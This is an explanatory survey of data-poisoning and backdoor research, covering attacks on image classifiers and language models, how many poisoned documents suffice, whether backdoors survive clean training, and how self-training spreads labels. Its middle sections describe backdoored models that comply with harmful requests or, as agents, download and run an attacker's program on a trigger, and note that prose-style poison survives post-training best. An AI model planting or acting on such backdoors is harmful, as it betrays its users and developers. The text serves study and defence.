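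Gradient matching avoids the need for a fixed set of features. Let *g* be the gradient that the chosen image would produce if it were in the training set with the wrong label. The attacker can't add that image, but can alter correctly labeled images until their combined gradient *h* points in nearly the same direction. A small training step on those images changes the chosen image's loss under the wrong label by about −η *g*·*h*, where η is the learning rate. This change is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions, so each such step brings the network closer to misclassifying an image it never sees in training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) reported using this method to cause the first targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs.

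### Backdoors as spare capacity

The 2,048 weights in the dog-and-fish experiment suggest that, in general, an attack works only if the model has room to learn the poison on top of its real task. Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a version of this in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define memorization capacity as the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any combination while still giving the right answer on real data. Under their assumptions, a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker. A capacity of *k* allows *k* triggers at once, each with its own target class.

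A linear classifier has spare capacity when real data don't use every dimension of the input space. If the inputs have *d* dimensions but all real data lie in a subspace with only *s*, the classifier's weights can change along at least *d* − *s* directions without affecting its output on real data, and an attacker can use any of these directions for a trigger. The dark corner pixel in the digit images is one example. If real data instead fill a solid region of the input space, a linear classifier has no spare capacity, because any tilt of its boundary that changes its answer on a triggered input also changes its answer on some real inputs.

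The number of poisoned examples that suffices in the theorem is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker accepts failure and δ is the risk that the whole attack fails. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is. It is the largest number of points that such models can label in every possible way. As in the logistic derivation, the amount of clean data doesn't appear. But the numbers are very cautious. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 color values each, and an attack success rate of 95%, the expression comes to about 61,000 poisoned examples, more than the whole training set. Actual attacks on CIFAR-10 took 75.

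The impossibility result also offers weaker protection than it seems to, because Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if the model can fit both the clean data and the poison without error. A real attacker can accept losing 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, so zero capacity in this sense doesn't rule out an attack that slightly lowers accuracy.

The same paper shows that limiting the size of the weights can help the developer detect poisoning. If the trigger is smaller than the margin that separates the clean classes, and there are enough poisoned examples, no model within the limit can fit all the training data. Some training error remains, so a developer who expected none can infer that something is wrong with the data.

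### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nothing in the data alone distinguishes a trigger from the other features a model learns to use to predict a label. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The resulting pictures were fairly plausible, and the trained model leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to another picture could make a model trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball". Earlier research had found the same effect with deer antlers in CIFAR-10.

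Anyone searching for poisoned examples must assume something about the trigger or the clean data. Many defenses rely on the assumption that poisoned examples stand out in the network's internal features, or that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a trigger that violates it.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength at *k* as *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the improvement from one more example, where *g*(*k*) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly *k* other examples with it are in the training data. They argue that an effective trigger must be strong at some *k*, since it has no effect at *k* = 0 but changes the model's output once all the poisoned examples are included. They also argue that any stronger natural feature would make a better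 backdoor than the attacker's trigger.

For each of eight attacks, they estimated strengths by training 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. In one attack, 1.5% of the training set carried a trigger and a wrong label. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the examples raised accuracy on triggered images from 20% to 85%, while clean accuracy fell from 87% to 85%. The procedure requires too much computation for large models, but the results support the assumption in most of the cases tested.

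The exception was an attack that poisoned 5% of the training set. The strength estimate ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one only 61% of the time, not much better than chance. Half of the training set still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the network to learn the trigger so well that another example made no difference. Similarly, in logistic regression, the push σ(*m* − *v*) approaches zero once *v* is well above *m*. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the 61% to 99%.

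Even where the method works, it finds influential features but can't show that somebody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each added picture of it quickly improves the model. A developer who deleted every example with a strong feature could lose some of the most useful examples in the training set.

### One poisoned example

Manoj and Blum's formula leaves a wide gap between the number of poisoned examples that theory guarantees will be enough and the number attackers need in practice. Other proofs had brought the guaranteed number down to one, but only for an attacker who knows all of the training data or its exact distribution. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one poisoned example can be enough for an attacker who has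 seen none of the data.

Their main case is a linear classifier with weights *f* that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C\sum_{i} \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\, f\cdot x_i)$$

with labels *y* of 1 or −1. The first term penalizes large weights, and *C* sets how much the data count against that penalty. The attacker knows *C*, the number *n* of training examples, the learning method, a limit *R* on the length of any clean input (as a vector), and a limit *B* on the size of the classifier's scores. The poisoned example has length *r*, points in a direction that the attacker picks at random, and carries the label 1.

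The argument is simplest if no clean example uses that direction. As long as the poisoned example's score is below 1, it pushes up the weight in that direction with force *Cr*, while the penalty pulls back with a force equal to the weight. They would balance at a weight of *Cr*, which gives the poisoned example a score of *Cr*². Any *r* above 1/√*C* therefore lifts the score to at least 1. Adding clean data doesn't prevent this, because the penalty stays the same size however many examples the sum contains. The best classifier's answers on clean data also don't change.

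A random direction won't be entirely unused. In a space with many dimensions, however, it is nearly at right angles to any given input. Let τ be a limit on the cosine of the angle between the poisoned example and each clean one. In the worst case all *n* clean examples push against the poison, and to outweigh them it needs a length of

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

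To use the backdoor, the attacker adds *B* copies of the poisoned example to an input. The input's own score is at least −*B* and the copies add at least *B*, so the total is at least zero and the classifier chooses the attacker's class.

For 50,000 images the size of those in CIFAR-10, τ has to be about 0.09 for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. By the formula, the poisoned example must then be more than 4,000 times as long as the longest genuine one. No such image exists, because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem shows that a single example can be enough in principle, but its guarantee covers only examples that the simplest check on the input values would reject.

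Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to networks with several layers, under stricter conditions. The layers must be very wide and must lack the constant terms that networks usually add, and training must leave the weights close to their random starting values. The attacker also needs to know how quickly the trained network's output can change near the poisoned example.

In their experiments, the attack worked with much smaller poisoned examples than the proof requires. Across several two-class tasks, one poisoned example made linear classifiers and small networks give the attacker's answer on every triggered test input. When the task was to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest genuine image, but the trigger added to test images was about four times as long as that image, too large to leave a valid picture. In a spam data set made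 of word counts, both the poisoned example and the trigger stayed within the length of genuine emails. The researchers did not test whether a filter for unusual training examples would catch the poisoned example.

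## How much poison is needed, and does clean training remove it?

Turner and colleagues needed about 75 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, or 0.15% of the data. For language models, it matters whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples, because their training sets keep growing. If it needs a fixed share, the attacker must write more poison for every larger model and at some point can't keep up, but if a fixed number is enough, a larger training set gives no protection.

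An attacker who plants a backdoor in a language model during pretraining also needs it to survive the training on clean data that developers do afterward. A dose of poison that installs a backdoor may be too small to make it persist.

### Share or number

Until 2025, researchers who studied pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used 0.1% of all tokens. A common rule for making the best use of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, so the attacker would control 260 million, as much text as a few thousand books.

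*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the joint study that Anand cites, tested the alternative. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

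The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

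The logistic derivation predicts this for a trigger that never occurs in clean data. The comparison between model sizes can't confirm it alone, because the larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their size might have offset a protective effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data make this less likely, since attack success stayed similar when the amount of clean text varied fourfold at a fixed model size.

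In further experiments on a single model, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also started from three checkpoints, the last trained on four times as much clean data as the first. All three learned the backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches.

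The attack needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive training steps on poison, and a batch yields only one step however much poison it contains. An outside attacker's documents would rarely share a batch anyway, because they would be scattered over a huge corpus.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

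Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and searched for a simple formula to fit the results. With *n* examples in total, β of them poisoned, it was

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 20 when *n* is 100,000. The researchers warn that a search with other mathematical operations might have found a different formula, but the raw results also show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on *n*. When they planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the data set had 1,000,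 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 examples in data sets of 1,000 to 10,000, for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with a one-word expression of agreement, and none contained a harmful answer. The open-weight models learned to agree and then often went on to answer the harmful request. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed and stopped there.

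The required number of poisoned examples doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it does depend on other factors, such as the training settings. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate of GPT-3.5 sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. This drop is in the direction expected from the logistic derivation but is smaller than the sixteenfold drop it implies, since the number of visits there is inversely proportional to the step size.

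Some attacks may also require poisoning a substantial share of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr on poisoning human preference data, the judgments developers use to reward good answers. In that study, poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not produce a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests.

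Share should also matter when the attacker wants to damage a model's performance in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data of language models and measured the relative increase Δ in their perplexity on clean text. It followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

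Halder and colleagues prove that *a* equals 2 in the simplest smooth case. The poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to its share, ε, and close to the best parameters for clean data, the loss grows with the square of the shift. Doubling the share would then quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which the paper attributes to rare but influential examples in the data. The damage depends on share because clean examples pull the parameters back toward their best values, but they have no such effect on a trigger they don't contain. However, Halder and colleagues didn't vary share and number independently, so only their theory supports the claim that the damage depends on share rather than number.

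### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, mixing in more clean data made little difference to how well attacks worked. Clarke and colleagues found settings in which more clean data made an attack much stronger.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers took a small network that already recognized handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label "7". The fine-tuning data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned, the network labeled 9.8% of them "7". Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the fine-tuning data raised the rate to 60.5%, and the network almost never answered "7" without the patch. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead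 lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the increase didn't come from simply having more data.

In the poisoned images alone, the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can fit the labels by learning that those digit shapes mean "7" and largely ignoring the patch. Clean images of the same digits, with their correct labels, rule this out and leave the patch as the only feature that explains the label "7" on the poisoned images. Correctly labeled frogs have the same effect when a poisoned frog is labeled "bird".

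Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these poisoned lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the instruction for requests without the name, the new copy answered in German to 72% of test questions that mentioned the name and to none of the others. Without the clean lists, longer training on the 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

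With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, success rose from zero without poison to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell back to zero when all were poisoned. In this setting, neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples is enough to predict the outcome.

The paper offers a simple regression model as an explanation. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the student shows a fraction *L* of the planted behavior when the trigger is present:

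$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

*q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The trigger is a small feature, so *c* is much larger than *a*. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise *L* above 0.25, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. That minimum was about 500 in the experiment with number lists.

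The effect depends heavily on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German. A developer who checks a purchased data set by training a model on it alone could therefore underestimate the harm it would do when mixed with similar clean data. The effect also appeared with more worrying behavior, though its size varied. Mixing examples of cheating on graded tasks with honest ones raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under the prompt used for cheating. With number lists from a misaligned model, the rate under the trigger peaked at 33.6% or 74.6%, depending on which model had written the clean lists. Apart from the digit classifier, all the tests involved fine-tuning two small language models, so it remains unclear how much of this happens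 in pretraining.

### Early evidence on survival

Training on clean data after the poisoning is different from mixing clean data with poison, because no more poison renews the backdoor. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors in a version of Anthropic's model Claude survived safety training. They had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the model on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outsider who can only post text on the web can't do this.

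Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them on clean data in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The second was direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse.

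With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean training. The first made some models write gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts that contained a trigger. The second made models repeat their confidential instructions, and the third, which had no trigger, made them favor certain products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after clean training. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million, were poisoned.

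Souly and colleagues found that clean training could gradually weaken a backdoor, though the speed varied widely. When they continued the pretraining of Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. Phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated it too at first, but soon only the trigger did, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

In fine-tuning, the attack's success depended on where the poison appeared in the data. Poison spread evenly worked best. Poison placed entirely at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean examples that followed eroded the backdoor, and 100,000 of them brought its success close to zero. Poison placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but failed when the learning rate shrank toward the end of training, as it commonly does.

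More targeted clean training weakened the backdoor much faster. The researchers fine-tuned their poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to refuse. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. These examples directly contradict the planted behavior, though they don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues state that they haven't shown an attack that survives realistic post-training, although later work sometimes cites them as having done so. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to planting one simple behavior in a model that has only gone through pretraining.

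### A backdoor that survives three clean stages

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studied a more dangerous behavior through a full training sequence. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

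All post-training data were clean. The models went through supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference optimization on about 9,000 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that software could check.

The study compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything once the agent was in use.

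The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, much like the poison that Zhang and colleagues used. Others resembled manuals, forum answers or change logs, and stated in prose that the trigger calls for the command. The prose worked far better. After all three stages, the path trigger worked on the 4-billion-parameter model 92.7% of the time when the poison was prose, and 3.2% of the time when it was conversations. The researchers suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a learned pattern of response but not a learned "fact".

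The 92.7% figure is generous because it counts a test prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The researchers argue that an agent in use meets a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives this measure for the prose poison, with the success rate for single tries in parentheses. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

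| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Company path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Company path | 4 billion | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
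| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

With the path trigger, the largest agent ran the attacker's command in about half of all single tries, so the backdoor is serious by either measure. With the rare characters, it ran the command in 1.8% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, the second figure would be 44%. The successes must therefore cluster in a minority of prompts, where the agent ran the command about one time in six, and repeated tries would help the attacker little on the rest.

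The later two stages barely changed these rates. How much of the backdoor supervised fine-tuning removed is harder to measure, because the attack's success rate rose during that stage. For the largest model and the path trigger, the success rate over 32 tries went from 30.2% to 92.0%. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't yet learned the format in which users and agents exchange messages, so it can't act on what it has learned. The figures therefore show how much of the backdoor remained at the end, but there is no proper starting value to compare it with.

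The gap between the two triggers also has more than one possible cause. The test prompts with the company path were requests to set up software, and downloading and running a program is a natural response to those. The prompts with the rare characters were unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloads or installation, so the type of request may account for part of the gap. The rare-character trigger also had stricter controls. On the same tasks without the rare characters, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. The paper does not report a comparable test of the same setup requests with a different path. However, the poisoned agents never produced the command on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, and unpoisoned agents never produced it on any prompt.

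Backdoors can also survive later training in models that write out their reasoning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the success of a targeted attack fell only from 81% to 80% after a further round of clean training. In a second poisoned model, it fell from 60% to 56% after preference optimization.

### The lowest dose that survived

The 0.1% poisoning rate in the main runs corresponds to about 500,000 documents, which is a lot for one attacker. *Agentic Backdoors* repeated the experiment at lower rates to find out whether fewer would be enough, using the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare-character trigger, with one run per rate.

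At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts, and in 4.0% of single tries. At 0.01%, the figures were 0.8% and 0.04%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, they were 1.4% and 0.07%, a slight rise that is probably noise. The 0.07% amounts to about 22 successes in 32,000 tries. The same model never produced the command without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor had survived, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

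These runs can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters, because the training set always had 100 billion tokens, so cutting the share to a tenth also cut the number to a tenth. The main runs have the same limitation, since every model received the same share and number. But the main runs do isolate the effect of model size, whereas in the main runs by Souly and colleagues, model size and the amount of clean data varied together.

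A few additional runs gave each model a training set in proportion to its size. These allow a rough comparison at a fixed number of documents, again with the rare characters and 32 tries:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share of tokens | Success after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
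| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results differ, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples alone does not decide the outcome. Their share of the training data alone does not seem to either, because the smallest model was not the most vulnerable. But each row is a single run, so these results don't support firm conclusions. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same trigger and dose gave final rates between 0.3% and 9.4%.

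The additional runs do show that 250 documents were too few for this attack, with no successes at any of the three sizes. The documents were shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens each instead of nearly 1,700, but ten times as many also achieved almost nothing. Although 250 documents are enough to cause gibberish straight after pretraining, they were not enough to cause a specific harmful action after three more training stages.

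### Larger models

In *Agentic Backdoors*, larger models were more vulnerable at the same dose. With the path trigger, the three runs of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, ended between 88% and 97%, and no run of a smaller model exceeded 84%. With the rare-character trigger, the ranges for different sizes overlapped. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Frontier models are far larger than any in the experiment, so this is a long extrapolation.

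Other results are mixed. Success also rose with model size in *Thought-Transfer*. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trend when they made models repeat confidential instructions, but no clear pattern in their other attacks. Tan and colleagues found about the same threshold at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. None of these studies found that larger models were generally safer. These results, and the near-constant number of documents in the study by Souly and colleagues, give developers little reason to hope that scale will solve the problem.

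### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Whether ordinary clean training removes a backdoor seems to depend on the amount of poison and on what behavior the clean data reinforce. Examples that contradicted the planted behavior removed backdoors fastest. The most durable backdoor was planted with half a million documents, and its trigger and command never appeared in post-training. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that earlier results were also inconsistent, with further fine-tuning partly restoring one group's poisoned models but not another's. They propose resetting and retraining only the parts of the network that poisoning changes most, which are mainly in its early layers.

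Developers rarely know a backdoor's trigger or the behavior it causes, so *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests an indirect way to remove it. The developer plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting a second backdoor erased the original one in about 56% of cases. In some of the other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed most of the original backdoors that remained. When this training taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When it taught the agent to point out the known trigger and refuse, the rate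 fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in one model, adding another backdoor erased only about 36% of them. All of the original backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the method has not been tested on backdoors acquired in pretraining.

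## How does self-training work, and when does it correct or spread a false label?

In the attacks described so far, poisoned examples came with fixed labels. In self-training, the model assigns labels to unlabeled examples and can revise them later. It may therefore correct a false label during training, but it may also spread the error to other examples.

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the few labeled examples.
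2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabeled example.
3. Keep the predictions to which the model gives a high probability, and treat them as labels.
4. Train on the labeled and newly labeled examples together, then go back to step 2.

Lee named these labels in *Pseudo-Label*. A pseudo-label is the class with the highest predicted probability, treated as if it were the true label. Some developers finish training one model, the teacher, before they train a new student on the teacher's pseudo-labels. Others let a single model relabel the data continually as it learns.

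Plain pseudo-labeling, which trains a model on its own predictions, may not improve the model. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) compared methods on CIFAR-10 with only 250 labeled images. Plain pseudo-labeling misclassified about 50% of test images, while training on the 250 labeled images alone, with strong augmentation, misclassified 39% to 42%. The paper's own method, also called FixMatch, misclassified 5%.

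Unlabeled data can add information about which inputs resemble each other. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes how labels spread through such data. The model first learns the labeled examples. Because small changes to an input usually change a network's output only a little, the model soon predicts the same labels for nearby unlabeled examples. Once it is confident enough in those predictions, it trains on these examples too, and the process repeats with their neighbors.

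### One FixMatch step

With its default settings, FixMatch uses 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images in each training step. For each unlabeled image, it makes a lightly augmented copy, which it may flip and shift by up to an eighth of its width or height. The model computes a probability for every class for this copy. If the highest probability is at least τ, normally 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image has no effect in this step.

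FixMatch then makes a strongly augmented copy of the image, for instance by rotating it, distorting its colors and blanking out a part. It trains the model to predict the pseudo-label for this copy, so the label for a difficult view of a frog comes from an easier view.

The full loss is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\,p_m(y\mid\alpha(x_b))\big) \;+\; \lambda_u\,\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\,H\big(\hat q_b,\,p_m(y\mid\mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

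where

- *x*_b is a labeled image, *p*_b its label, and *B* the number of labeled images in the step
- *u*_b is an unlabeled image, and μ the number of unlabeled images per labeled one (7 by default)
- α is the light augmentation and 𝒜 the strong one
- *p*ₘ(*y* | ·) is the model's set of probabilities for the classes *y*, given an image
- *q*_b is that set for the lightly augmented copy of *u*_b, and *q̂*_b is its most probable class
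- *H* is the cross-entropy, the usual negative-logarithm loss
- 𝟙(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't
- λᵤ is the weight of the unlabeled part (1 by default).

The unlabeled part of the loss is divided by the total number of unlabeled images, μ*B*, including those below the confidence threshold. It therefore stays small early in training, when few predictions are confident, and grows as the model improves.

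Sohn and colleagues tested several thresholds on one set of 250 labels. These figures are from the end of training:

| Threshold τ | Unlabeled images used | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

A high confidence threshold removes some wrong pseudo-labels, but many remain because a model can be confident in a wrong label. At a threshold of 0.95, about 1,700 of the roughly 50,000 unlabeled images had a wrong pseudo-label. At 0.99, 2% of the selected labels were wrong, although at most 1% would have been if the model's probabilities were accurate.

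Strong augmentation matters even more. When Sohn and colleagues trained on lightly augmented copies instead, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

FixMatch combines pseudo-labels with consistency training, in which a model learns to give the same answer for differently altered copies of an input. Three earlier methods do this in other ways:

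- **MixMatch:** Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, average the predictions for two augmented copies, sharpen the result (60% and 40% become 69% and 31%), and train on blends of two images and their labels.
- **UDA:** Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, also use a threshold and a strongly augmented copy, but train on sharpened probabilities instead of a single class.
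- **Mean teacher:** Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, take the target probabilities from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's, and use no threshold.

### One wrong label in a dense cluster

Consider ten unlabeled pictures of frogs that look so alike that their augmented copies overlap. The model has labeled nine of them "frog" and one "bird". Consistency training pushes it to treat all ten alike, so suppose that it gives each the same probability *p* of being a frog. The total loss is

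$$-9\log p - \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.9. The model now predicts "frog" for the mislabeled picture as well. At a threshold of 0.8, which Xie and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, all ten pictures get the label "frog" in the next round. No label then opposes it, and *p* rises toward 1.

FixMatch uses a threshold of 0.95, so at a probability of 0.9 it would ignore all ten pictures for now, which also removes the wrong label. With one wrong label among 20 pictures, *p* would reach 0.95 and FixMatch would label all 20 as frogs.

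A false label from a person is much harder to correct. FixMatch never revises human labels, and it averages the labeled and unlabeled losses separately. With 250 labeled images, 50,000 unlabeled ones and λᵤ = 1, one labeled image counts as much as 200 pseudo-labeled ones. If a person had labeled the tenth frog "bird", the best *p* would be 9/209, or about 4%, and the model would relabel the other nine as birds. Correct human labels on similar frogs could prevent this, but a set of only 250 labeled images may not include any.

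### The expansion condition

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that correct neighbors can fix false pseudo-labels across whole classes. They call two inputs neighbors if an altered copy of one can also be an altered copy of the other, where altering includes augmentation and small changes to the pixels. For a set *V* of examples from one class, let *P*(*V*) be its share of the class and *N*(*V*) the set together with all its neighbors. The class satisfies the expansion condition with factor *c* if every small enough *V* has

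$$P(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P(V),\,1\}$$

No small group of frogs is cut off from the other frogs. A group is small if its share of the frog class is no larger than the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class.

The main guarantee requires that share to be below a third and *c* to be above 3. It applies to the student that best fits the pseudo-labels while also giving consistent answers for neighbors, with suitable weights on the two goals. This student's error is at most

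$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,E + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,s$$

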